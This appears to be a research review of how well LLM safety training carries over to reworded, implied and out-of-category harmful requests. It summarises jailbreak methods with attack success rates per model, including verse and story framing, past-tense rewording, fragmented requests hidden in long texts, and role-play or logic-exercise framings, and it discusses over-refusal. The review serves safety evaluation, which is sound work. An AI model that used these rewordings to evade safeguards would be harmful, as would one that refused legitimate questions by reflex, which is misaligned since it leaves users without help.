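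The researchers ran a stricter version of the test on GPT-4, in which a question counted only if it got a harmful answer in at least three of four tries. Derived questions succeeded for 82% of the seed prompts and paraphrases for 41%. The paraphrases worked for eight of the ten prompts about hacking and eight of ten about government decision-making, but for only one of ten about disinformation. Rewording requests in the past tense had produced much the same pattern, which suggests that some subjects are more sensitive to rewording than others, regardless of how the request is reworded.

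### Models of 2025 and 2026

Leading models now differ little on direct requests. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open and 8 commercial models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. On the direct requests in AdvBench, GPT-5.2 had an ASR of 0.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 1.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.9%. GPT-4o mini scored 1.7%, although the same model family had reached 83% in the past-tense test. A model with a direct-request ASR near zero may therefore still be very unsafe when requests are reworded. Li and colleagues did not test the commercial models on reworded requests.

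Researchers tested open models on collections that included 56 jailbreak techniques, from role-play to encoded text. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next ranked safest, and newer Qwen, GLM and Mistral models did better than their predecessors. However, three open models from 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The ranking also includes attacks that plant text at the start of the model's reply, so it is weak evidence of how safely models handle rewording alone.

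Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as verse, telling it to keep the task and add nothing harmful. They then sent each version once to 25 models from nine companies. Three of the tested models, including DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The attack success rate (ASR) across all models was 8% for prose and 43% for verse.

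| Developer | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62 points |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 57 points |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% | 56 points |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 49 points |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 46 points |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38 points |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23 points |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 7 points |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3 points |

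Developers differ much more in verse than in prose. Qwen3-Max had an ASR of 2.9% in prose and 55.4% in verse, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 2.1% and 9.7%. Bisconti and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its weakness to verse better than its size did. The increases appeared in models trained with RLHF and with related methods, so preference training alone does not determine the size of the gap. The training data, other safety training and any filters probably account for much of the difference, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

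A small gap does not always mean that safety training has taught a model to recognise the harm in the new wording. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model was the safest in verse (1.5%, against 6.1% for the full model), and Claude Haiku 4.5 was safer in verse than in prose. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand the request in a poem, or may refuse by default when a request looks odd.

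Models that resist harmful requests in verse can also still answer them in other styles. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up that hid harmful requests inside stories, reports a mean ASR of 71.3% across 26 models. OpenAI's models ranged from 35% to 57%, although its three GPT-5 models had answered no more than 10% of 20 hand-written poems in the earlier study. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ASR on the stories, at 33%, up from 10% on the hand-written poems. Even the models that resisted the stories rarely identified the harmful content in them, which again suggests they were generally cautious more than they recognized the harm. The stories and poems did not contain matching requests, so the increases do not measure the effect of style alone.

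Recent evidence on past-tense rephrasing conflicts. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) used 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variations each, and found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust but most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more consistently. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, compared older attacks, including the past tense, with their own. When 100 harmful requests were put in the past tense, the attack success rate was 61% for GPT-4o, 61% for o3 and 45% for GPT-5, with a mean of 57% across 11 models.

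Differences in judging may explain part of the conflict. Xu and colleagues used a judge that looked only at the response and counted it as a failure if it contained information someone could plausibly misuse, so an ordinary history lesson might fail. Examples from OpenAI's tests show how much answers to past-tense requests can vary. Asked about past methods of promoting racism, Claude Opus 4 listed segregation laws, propaganda and other things a history textbook would cover. Asked how restaurant owners had once deceived health inspectors, o4-mini described how to forge a year of records and tamper with meters. The o4-mini answer is useful to someone planning the same thing today, while Claude's mostly isn't. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader made many errors, more of them on Claude's responses than on those of its own models.

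Xu and colleagues applied the same broad judging standard to every attack, so their results are still informative. The other seven attacks, which included role-play, encoded text and requests hidden in code, succeeded against o3 at most 8% of the time, compared with 61% for past-tense requests. Either o3 is much weaker on past-tense questions, or these questions are especially likely to draw out historical information that this judge counts as harmful, or both. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is more useful for tracking change over time because the requests and the judge were the same. It suggests a modest improvement, with the attack success rate falling from 61% to 45%.

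The gaps between direct and rephrased requests have narrowed for some developers and some rewordings, but they have not closed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 models had only small gaps between prose and verse requests, while many competitors' models had gaps of 40 points or more. MLCommons tested 39 systems with a mix of jailbreaks, and all of them scored worse than on its ordinary safety test. Some 2026 models still have large gaps, such as Gemma-4-31B, which differs by about 50 points between blunt and soft wordings.

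Developers' own reports on the newest commercial models suggest progress, but they do not compare how the same model responds to plain and reworded requests. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that its standard tests had become "relatively saturated", so it now uses difficult conversations based on real use. On hard requests from real use and from people trying to break the model, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests.

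## Requests whose harm must be inferred

In an indirect request, the reader has to infer the harm, whereas a request rephrased in verse or in the past tense still states its aim. A user can convey ill intent without harmful words, for example by asking for a toast to a colleague's "special friendship" with the boss, to hint that she didn't earn her promotion. A user can also spread the evidence of a harmful aim across a long text. A file of notes might mention an email account and identify it pages later as a former partner's, while the user asks only for a summary of what to do. In other cases the user has no harmful aim but a wrong answer would be dangerous, as when a child asks whether an umbrella would slow a jump from a roof. The model then needs to answer correctly rather than refuse.

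### Preference training on implied intent

The most direct test of preference training on implied intent is in *Equilibrate RLHF*, by Tan, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025). The paper sorts safety prompts into three types. "Explicit" prompts contain a risky term or fact but no ill intent, such as a question from someone who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous. "Implicit" prompts convey ill intent without risky terms, for instance through sarcasm or insinuation. "Mixed" prompts have both risky content and ill intent, so a direct harmful request is closest to this type, not the explicit one.

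The researchers further trained two small chat models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 260,000 general examples plus varying amounts of safety data. GPT-4 judged what share of their responses were harmless. As the amount of safety data grew, Qwen2's score on implicit prompts rose quickly and then levelled off. Its score on explicit prompts kept rising but never reached 90%.

Another experiment with DPO fixed the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raised the number of explicit ones from zero to 100,000. At first, the scores on both types rose rapidly, so training on requests with risky terms also helped with implied intent. Further explicit examples improved only the explicit score. Using more than 3,000 implicit examples made little difference.

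The final mix was 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed safety examples. The table shows how often Qwen2 gave unsafe responses before and after DPO with these 14,000 examples.

| Type of prompt | Unsafe before | Unsafe after DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit (ill intent, no risky terms) | 35.2% | 9.6% | 73% |
| Mixed (ill intent and risky terms) | 42.5% | 20.3% | 52% |
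| Explicit (risky terms, no ill intent) | 43.1% | 29.5% | 32% |

PPO, a common algorithm for the second step of RLHF, produced the same order, with reductions of 76%, 45% and 33%. Tan and colleagues infer that a fairly small number of examples can teach a model how to respond to ill intent, but preference training can't supply facts the model never learned. They give the example of acetaminophen, a common painkiller also called paracetamol, and acetomorphine, which is heroin. A model that doesn't know the difference may help with the wrong one or refuse to discuss either. In support of this explanation, a model trained with their own variant of DPO went from 73% to 90% on explicit prompts when it could look up outside information and check its own answers.

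The training removed a larger share of failures on implied intent than on openly harmful prompts. However, the training data included thousands of implicit prompts that the researchers had made in the same way as the test prompts, although with different intents. Even the experiment that varied the explicit examples always included at least 1,000 implicit ones. The study therefore shows that preference training can make a model safer on implied intent when the data cover it, but not how much safety would carry over from direct requests alone.

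The scores also depend on content rules that many other judges would not apply. One implicit prompt asks what happened in Beijing in the 1980s, and a response counts as unsafe if it mentions a sensitive political event of 1989. Such an answer would not be a safety failure by the standards of HarmBench or StrongREJECT.

Adding more safety data also lowered Qwen2's scores on general benchmarks. Before training, the model's safety score was 55% on 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app, and its general average was 80%. After DPO with 20,000 safety examples, its safety score was 70% and its general average 79%. With 60,000 examples, they were 77% and 71%. Ordinary DPO on the chosen mix of 14,000 examples reached 75% on the search prompts and kept the general average at 80%, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered at least as much as their number.

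### Aims scattered over a long text

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. A model split each one into two, three or four fragments, none of which contained the whole request. In the control condition, the request appeared word for word. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. The fragments appeared either on their own or inside passages of up to 64,000 tokens from old books (a token is a word or part of one).

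A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the response fully carried out the original request, counted as a failure. The table gives the resulting ASR for seven of the 15 models. The figures for composed requests are averages over the three ways of splitting them.

| Model | Stated, no extra text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Composed, no extra text | Composed, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
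| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 2% | 9% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 3% | 67% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 8% | 64% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 4% | 65% | 85% |
| Average of all 15 | 0% | 5% | 45% | 58% |

None of the models carried out a stated request without surrounding text, but on average they carried out 45% of the composed requests. Surrounding text widened this gap for most models, and for gpt-oss-120b it accounted for most of it.

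Models could usually combine the fragments. When the researchers split up harmless aims in the same way, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them. With harmful aims in four fragments and 64,000 tokens of text, attacks on the same model succeeded 60% of the time. A model that couldn't connect the fragments would have had trouble carrying out the request, so poor comprehension would tend to lower that rate.

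Some of the 45-point gap between the stated and composed prompts may also arise because the fragments could contain specific technical details, so a composed prompt sometimes supplied part of the answer as well as the aim. Arranging facts that the user has already provided is easier than producing them, and often less harmful. However, 54% of the split requests had at least one fragment with a sign of danger, so the models often had some warning.

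More reasoning before the answer helped. With 64,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-120b's ASR on composed requests was 88% at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. The researchers also examined the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, in 73% of cases the model put the fragments together without recognizing the harm, and in another 20% it gave a warning but complied. At the highest setting, these figures fell to 13% and 10%. Most of the failures at the lowest setting were failures to recognize the harm, which a stronger tendency to refuse recognized harm would not fix.

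The study also compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that had extra safety training.

| Model | ASR, stated | ASR, composed | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

SafePATH and STAR-1 both removed every failure on stated requests. On composed requests, the relative reduction in failures was 73% for SafePATH and only 32% for STAR-1. These results compare models before and after training, but both methods use SFT rather than preference training. SafePATH trains the model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with a short safety reminder, and STAR-1 trains it on about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. DPO or RLHF on the same prompts might have generalized to composed requests better or worse.

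The over-refusal figures make the safety gains less impressive. The model trained with STAR-1 refused more than a third of XSTest's harmless prompts, yet it complied with 45% of the composed harmful requests. The training seems to have made it more likely to refuse prompts with alarming words without making it reliably detect harmful aims.

### Harmless questions with dangerous wrong answers

In *Beyond Jailbreaks*, Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025) built a test called JailFlipBench from 413 yes-or-no questions on 22 topics, including health, machinery and weather. One question asks whether a person can fly by holding an umbrella. Each question has two versions, one where "yes" is the dangerous answer and one where "no" is. The researchers also rewrote both versions in seven other styles, including slang, compact wording, Chinese and German, for a total of 6,608 prompts.

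Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered between 81% and 94% of neutrally worded questions correctly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 averaged 95.2% on the original wording, 88.1% on compact wording and 85.5% on slang. Slang tripled the rate of wrong answers, from 4.8% to 14.5%, although the questions were harmless and nobody was trying to deceive the model. Not every wrong answer would hurt someone, since these figures count only the "yes" or "no", not whether the explanation was convincing.

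Training a model to refuse would not solve this problem, because someone who asks about the umbrella needs to hear that it won't work. Preference training might still help if the people comparing responses reliably prefer true ones. JailFlipBench can't show whether it does, because Zhou and colleagues tested only finished models. But it does show that a model with a very low ASR on harmful requests can still cause harm in other ways.

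### Implied prejudice in 2026 models

*When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* tests four recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. Its prompts imply a prejudice without stating it in openly harmful words. They come from three collections, which cover social stereotypes, veiled hate speech and code that discriminates against a group. A single prompt had a mean attack success rate of 23%. The paper's multi-turn attack, which builds on what the prompt leaves unsaid, averaged 78% in one variant and 67% in the other. Two older multi-turn attacks reached 23% and 18%.

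Letting Claude Opus 5.5 reason for longer reduced the stronger variant's attack success rate from 95% to 80% on stereotypes, from 88% to 82% on veiled hate speech, and from 70% to 65% on code.

The study attributes the weakness to safety training that matches openly harmful prompts with refusals and neglects unstated context, but its experiments can't confirm this. The single prompts already implied a prejudice, and the researchers did not test an openly worded version for comparison. The rise from 23% to 78% therefore measures the effect of using a conversation instead of a single prompt, rather than the effect of leaving the harm unstated. The researchers also did not compare models before and after preference training.

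Another difficulty is that the judge checked whether a response contained stereotypical, hateful or discriminatory content, and in some responses the model was describing a prejudice as another person's view. Three annotators checked whether the stereotypes in 100 cases were relevant, distinct and about the right group, but they did not judge whether the model should have spelled them out. A teacher preparing a lesson on prejudice could want such an explanation.

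### When is answering a failure?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do in cases like the teacher's. Some think it should take into account any harmful intent it could have inferred. They argue that a model able to connect scattered facts well enough to answer can also work out what the answer is for, and that attackers will exploit any model that doesn't. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* calls for models that infer a user's intent from the likely consequences and refuse harmful requests on that basis. Scoring based on this view counts a response as a failure if it serves the hidden aim, so the best possible ASR is zero and a refusal is never a mistake.

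The opposing view is that people also make ambiguous requests for innocent reasons. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer could help someone make a dangerous compound, but people also need it to stay safe. Anthropic tells Claude not to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe and generally to give people the benefit of the doubt. Claude may still decline if a dishonest asker could do serious enough harm with the answer, even if this particular person is honest.

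On this view, a score must also count unnecessary refusals as errors. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does this by judging a response to an ambiguous request on how it treats the legitimate reading, and it also accepts a clarifying question. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions for a model to ask one clarifying question when the missing information would change the safe response. OpenAI's safe-completion training avoids part of the dispute by judging the response's content instead of the user's intent.

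The choice of standard can greatly change a model's score. *HARMTRANSFORM* (Zhu, 2025) used language models to turn 100 openly harmful requests into implicit ones. For three of the four methods, a judge found that only 73% to 77% of the new requests kept the harmful intent. Others were so mild that a human reader could not have told them from harmless questions. If a benchmark kept all of these requests and scored responses against the original aims, a model could respond correctly to every request and still appear to fail on about a quarter of them.

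That objection is much weaker for the long-context study. A separate check found that the fragments still implied the original harmful request in 98% of cases, which makes an innocent reading unlikely. The objection is stronger for a single mild question, such as the one about account recovery. A fair test of inferred intent would require different responses to that question with and without the remark about the former partner.

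In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 115 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. They hold that a model should help fully with the benign version, give limited help with the ambiguous one and refuse or redirect the malicious one. Their score gives credit for helpfulness only when the response is safe, so a model can't score well by refusing everything or answering everything.

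Models often gave limited help that was still unsafe. Averaged over 20 models, 58% of responses that discussed the ambiguous topic only in general terms were unsafe, about the same as when the model simply answered the request (52%). When the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 19% were unsafe. These figures depend on a judgement that people also find difficult. When four annotators rated harm from 0 to 3, an annotator's rating differed from the average of the other three by 0.56 points on ambiguous requests, about twice as much as on benign or malicious ones.

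Each ambiguous request also had four paraphrases that kept its meaning and ambiguity. On average, the models responded safely to all five versions of 53% of the requests and unsafely to all five versions of 21%. For the remaining 25%, they responded safely to some versions and unsafely to others. That inconsistency is hard to justify on either view, since the user's likely intent was the same in every version. Randomness in the responses and errors by the automatic grader may explain some of it.

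To find out why models gave unsafe responses, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the ambiguous prompt again, without its earlier response, and asked whether the prompt should get an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models often chose the unrestricted answer, which suggests that they had not recognized the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had earlier answered the same prompt with unsafe details.

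## Harms and target groups left out of training

An out-of-category request is one whose aim itself was not covered in the model's safety training. If the training data covered breaking into accounts but not ruining a reputation, would the model still refuse to write false reviews of the former partner's business?

### The leave-one-out test

Researchers can rarely tell whether a commercial model's safety training carries over to harms or target groups left out of it, because they don't know what was in the safety data. With an open model, they can run a leave-one-out test, in which they remove every example of one category from the preference data, train the model on the rest and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on the missing category.

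The most informative version of this test compares three copies of the model. Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) on reputation requests is 80% before training, 8% after training on every category, and 32% after training on every category except reputation. The relative reductions are 90% and 60%, so training on the other categories provided two-thirds of the protection. Without the copy trained on every category, we wouldn't know how much further training on reputation requests could lower the ASR.

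Harm categories also overlap. A request to hack someone's account and post humiliating messages from it involves both hacking and reputational harm, so it has to be removed from the training data if either category is being left out. The starting model also matters, because most open chat models have already had safety training, and a category missing from the new preference data may not be new to them.

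### Unequal protection for different groups

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested whether models resist hateful requests targeting some groups better than others. Their benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese about 16 minority groups, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. Each prompt combines a hateful statement from an existing collection, a short scenario and one of four framing strategies. The strategies are giving the model a role to play, encoding the request in an unusual format, breaking it into steps, and presenting the prejudice as an exercise in logic. A large Qwen model wrote the prompts, with instructions to treat the prejudice as an established fact so that the tested model couldn't just correct it.

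The researchers ran the prompts on 14 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Three large models, including one of the 14 tested, judged each response by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels 90.5% of the time. The results are defence rates, or one minus the attack success rate (ASR).

A single score for hate speech would have hidden the differences between target groups. Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42% between groups. Qwen3-32B resisted 31% of the prompts about Black people, but only 7% of those about people with mental disabilities and 8% of those about people with physical disabilities. Across the models, the English defence rate was about 12 points above average for Black people and 8 points below average for people with disabilities. In Portuguese, it was 5 points above average for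 Black people and 4 points below for people with disabilities.

Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorise protections for particular groups instead of learning a general idea of harm. But the prompts for different groups started from different hateful statements. One of the English statements is only that Asians are usually short, which is much milder than many slurs. MiJaBench balances the number of prompts per group but not the severity of the statements, so some of the differences between groups may come from the statements themselves. Brito and colleagues also couldn't check how often each group appeared in the models' safety data, so they can't show that missing data caused the weak protection.

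Defence rates varied more between target groups in larger models. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the average defence rate rose from 2% to 16%, and the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. Part of the increase in standard deviation is arithmetic, since a model that resists almost nothing can't differ much between groups, but it also roughly doubled as a share of the average. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, did better than most. It resisted 36% of the English prompts, compared with 28% for GPT-4o mini, and its standard deviation was 5.9 points.

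### DPO with one group or one framing missing

Brito and colleagues then used the 1B Llama model for two leave-one-out tests with DPO. In each training pair, the rejected response was the model's own harmful answer and the chosen response was a refusal by Gemini. The first test left out every prompt about Native Americans, and the second left out every prompt that used the logic-exercise framing, where the model was weakest.

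| Left out of DPO training | Defence rate before | Defence rate after | ASR before | ASR after | Relative reduction in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 32% | 73% | 68% | 27% | 60% |
| Logic-exercise framing | 6% | 39% | 94% | 61% | 35% |

Training on other target groups removed 60% of the failures on the group left out, and training on other framings removed 35% of the failures on the framing left out. Unlike tests of finished models, these figures compare the same model before and after preference training, so they are fairly direct evidence that DPO can protect against requests unlike those in its training data.

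The comparison between the two results is less certain because it depends on the measure. In the DPO formula, training multiplies the odds of refusing. The odds of a safe response rose about sixfold for the group left out of training and tenfold for the framing left out. Training may therefore have affected the framing at least as strongly, but safe responses to it were so rare at the start that the model still failed most of the time. These odds are only a rough guide, since each averages over many prompts.

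The starting refusal rate may also help explain why Menezes and colleagues found no effect from DPO on their Brazilian model, which refused almost no harmful requests before DPO. A sixfold increase in the odds of refusal would raise a 2% refusal rate to only 11%, and a small test could miss that increase.

The two MiJaBench tests cover one small model and one omission of each kind. Leaving out Native Americans was also a fairly easy test, because models' defence rates for them were close to average and the training data still included attacks on several other ethnic groups, which probably resemble the missing prompts. Leaving out people with disabilities would have been a harder test, because defence rates for them were low and fewer of the remaining groups are similar. There is also no score after training for the groups that stayed in the data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining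 27% ASR is due to the omission.

All the training prompts were adversarial. The tests therefore show that training on some elaborate attacks can help a model resist others, but not that training on direct requests would do the same.

The absence of harmless prompts is a more serious problem because without them, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge, they can't assess over-refusal. A model that refused every elaborate prompt about an ethnic group would get a perfect defence rate for Native Americans, but it would also refuse a teacher who wanted a role-play about the history of a stereotype. The trained model didn't refuse everything, since it still gave harmful answers to 61% of the prompts with the missing framing. But it may have learned to refuse prompts that look like role-play or code, whatever their purpose.

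### Training on one harm and testing another

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had better controls, but it used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. The researchers first trained a version of Mistral 7B only to be helpful, and it gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 HarmBench requests. Since this model had almost no safety behaviour, later improvements must have come from the new training.

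The researchers trained 12 safer versions, each on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. For each safety example, the helpful-only model answered a harmful prompt, then a much larger model criticised the answer and rewrote it to fit a written constitution. One prompt asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and the original answer listed more than 35. After three rounds of rewriting, the answer was a refusal that gave moral reasons and suggested better ways to deal with the conflict.

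Three of the four constitutions drew on major ethical theories, which judge actions by their consequences, by moral duties or by the virtues they express. The fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. For each constitution, one model trained on a broad range of harms, one only on harassment and one only on illegal activities.

To keep the omitted categories out of training, the researchers used two language models to check 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two prompts that contained it. The same check found no misinformation in 700 prompts about illegal activities. The table shows the average share of harmful responses across the four constitutions, with the range in brackets.

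| Test category | Helpful-only model | Broad training | Narrow training without this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm | 98% | 10% (8–14%) | 39% (32–44%), trained on harassment |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% (3–24%) | 20% (13–29%), trained on illegal activities |

Broad training reduced harmful responses by about 90% for both misinformation and chemical and biological harm. Training on a few hundred examples of one harm also gave considerable protection against another. Training on harassment alone reduced harmful responses for chemical and biological harm by 60%, which left about four times as many as broad training did. Training on illegal activities alone reduced harmful responses for misinformation by 77%, which left about twice as many as broad training did.

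Results depend on which categories remain in training as well as which one is left out. After training on illegal activities alone, the average rate of harmful responses on chemical and biological requests was only 9%, about the same as after broad training. This may not be generalisation, because the researchers screened the illegal-activity prompts for misinformation but not for chemical or biological content. One of the study's test prompts in the chemical and biological category is a question about where to buy party drugs, which could equally count as an illegal activity.

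Del Pinal and colleagues explain the transfer with the persona selection model, which holds that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If examples about harassment select a character with moral objections to harming people, the same character would also object to helping with a chemical weapon. In support of this explanation, most of the models came to favour the ethical theory behind their constitution without being trained on questions about ethical theories. The duty-based model trained only on harassment gave the duty-based response to 96% of items about duty, compared with 63% for the helpful-only model.

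Preference training might select a character in the same way, but this experiment can't show that. The training responses also gave moral reasons, which may have helped the models generalise more than short, standard refusals would have. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so these scores don't measure whether the models also became less willing to answer harmless ones.

### When a category has only a few examples

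Training sets often contain only a few examples of a category. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how well ordinary DPO worked in this situation. It used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had been removed, so the models had to relearn safe behaviour from the preference data.

After DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 16.5% of test prompts in well-covered categories and 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Before DPO, they gave harmful responses about 85% of the time across the test sets. If both groups started near that average, DPO reduced harmful responses by about 81% in the well-covered categories and 65% in the poorly covered ones. Some of this difference may be because the poorly covered categories are harder.

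The study also tested a revised form of DPO that presents the training pairs in order of difficulty. It lowered the rate of harmful responses to 4.4% in the well-covered categories and 7.5% in the poorly covered ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* emphasises that the poorly covered categories improved more, by 22 percentage points against 12. Relative to ordinary DPO, however, harmful responses fell by about three quarters in both groups. The models were still about 1.7 times as likely to respond harmfully in the poorly covered categories as in the well-covered ones.

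Safety training can make a model easier to attack on some categories of harm. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training through reinforcement learning, and measured how much computation an attacker needed to get harmful output. The safety-trained version was much harder to attack on harassment and misinformation. But on cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs, a sustained attack could extract harmful output more efficiently from the safety-trained version than from the original. The study gives uneven training data as a likely reason for such differences, citing evidence that some harms receive more than three times as many examples as others.

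Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, propose changing DPO to reduce this unevenness. Ordinary DPO applies the same safety standard to every preference pair, so a model can do well on average while remaining weak on a few harms. Cat-DPO gives each harm category its own safety margin. The margin tightens while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes as the model improves. A tighter margin strengthens the training on that category.

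Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other forms of preference training on two language models. Cat-DPO reduced the variance in safety across categories and the gap between the best and worst categories, while average helpfulness and harmlessness improved. But it needs training pairs from a category to adjust that category's margin, so it can correct for a harm that the model handles poorly but not directly for one that the developers left out.

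### Shared weights for different harms

If a model uses some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful answer, this might explain any transfer of safety training from one harm to another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for shared weights by removing small numbers of weights and observing what changed.

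They first collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. For each weight w, they then calculated

score = w × (rate of change of L as w changes)

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer. If a weight has a strongly negative score, setting it to zero should raise L and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed at most about 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

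To test transfer between harms, researchers chose which weights to remove using requests about one type of harm, then measured the effect on another. They excluded training requests that belonged to both. Removing weights found with malware requests greatly reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content. Nearly all the other combinations of harms gave similar results. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially but had almost nothing in common with the weights for answering trivia questions.

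As a side effect, the removal made the models refuse more often in general, including on harmless questions about financial advice. But refusals can't explain the whole drop in harmful answers, because the drop was also sharp after the researchers had disabled the models' ability to refuse. With refusal disabled, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

Preference training may help create this separation between harmful answers and other abilities. Orgad and colleagues examined Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. After pretraining and SFT, removing the weights worked mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect largely disappeared when they disabled refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, removing them also worked without refusals. But each later stage had more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues note that only a controlled experiment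 could separate the effect of safety training from that of additional training.

If DPO on malware requests weakens weights that the model also needs to write hate speech, the model should become worse at writing both. But DPO can also lower its loss without changing those weights, by making the model refuse prompts that resemble the training prompts. The model can then still produce harmful answers to any request it doesn't refuse. Orgad and colleagues found that refusing and producing harmful answers depend on largely separate weights, and that they could impair either one without much affecting the other.

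Existing models also show that shared weights don't guarantee equal protection across target groups. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was one of the main models in the weight-removal experiments and one of the 14 that Brito and colleagues tested on MiJaBench, where protection varied by target group in every model family.

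## How benchmark design decides what is seen

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) was 1%, 57% or 88%, depending on the wording and the number of tries. Someone who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the model. The choice of requests, the judge and the way researchers average the results also affect the ASR, and each can hide a safety gap or make it look larger.

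Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing ASRs. First, the rates must measure comparable things. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show which drug was better, however many patients it had. Second, each rate must be accurate, which means that the test requests are harmful and the judge applies the intended standard. A safety gap is the difference between two ASRs, so it has to meet both conditions.

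### Repeated and doubtful requests

Many studies draw on the same few collections of harmful requests, so flaws in those collections affect much of the evidence. *Intent Laundering*, a paper from the data company Labelbox, measured how repetitive AdvBench is. It used a small language model to turn each of the 520 requests into numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as an exact match. More than 45% of the requests had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% had a near-copy, compared with 16% of the requests in HarmBench and just over 6% of the problems in a sample of school mathematics as large as AdvBench.

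Repetition gives some harms extra weight and makes a test look larger than it is. When the researchers kept one request from each group of near-copies, using a threshold of 0.9, only 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests remained. Whether a model has learned to refuse a repeated request or fails on it, the result counts for every copy, so repetition can raise or lower the ASR. It probably makes recent models look safer than they are, because they refuse nearly everything in AdvBench.

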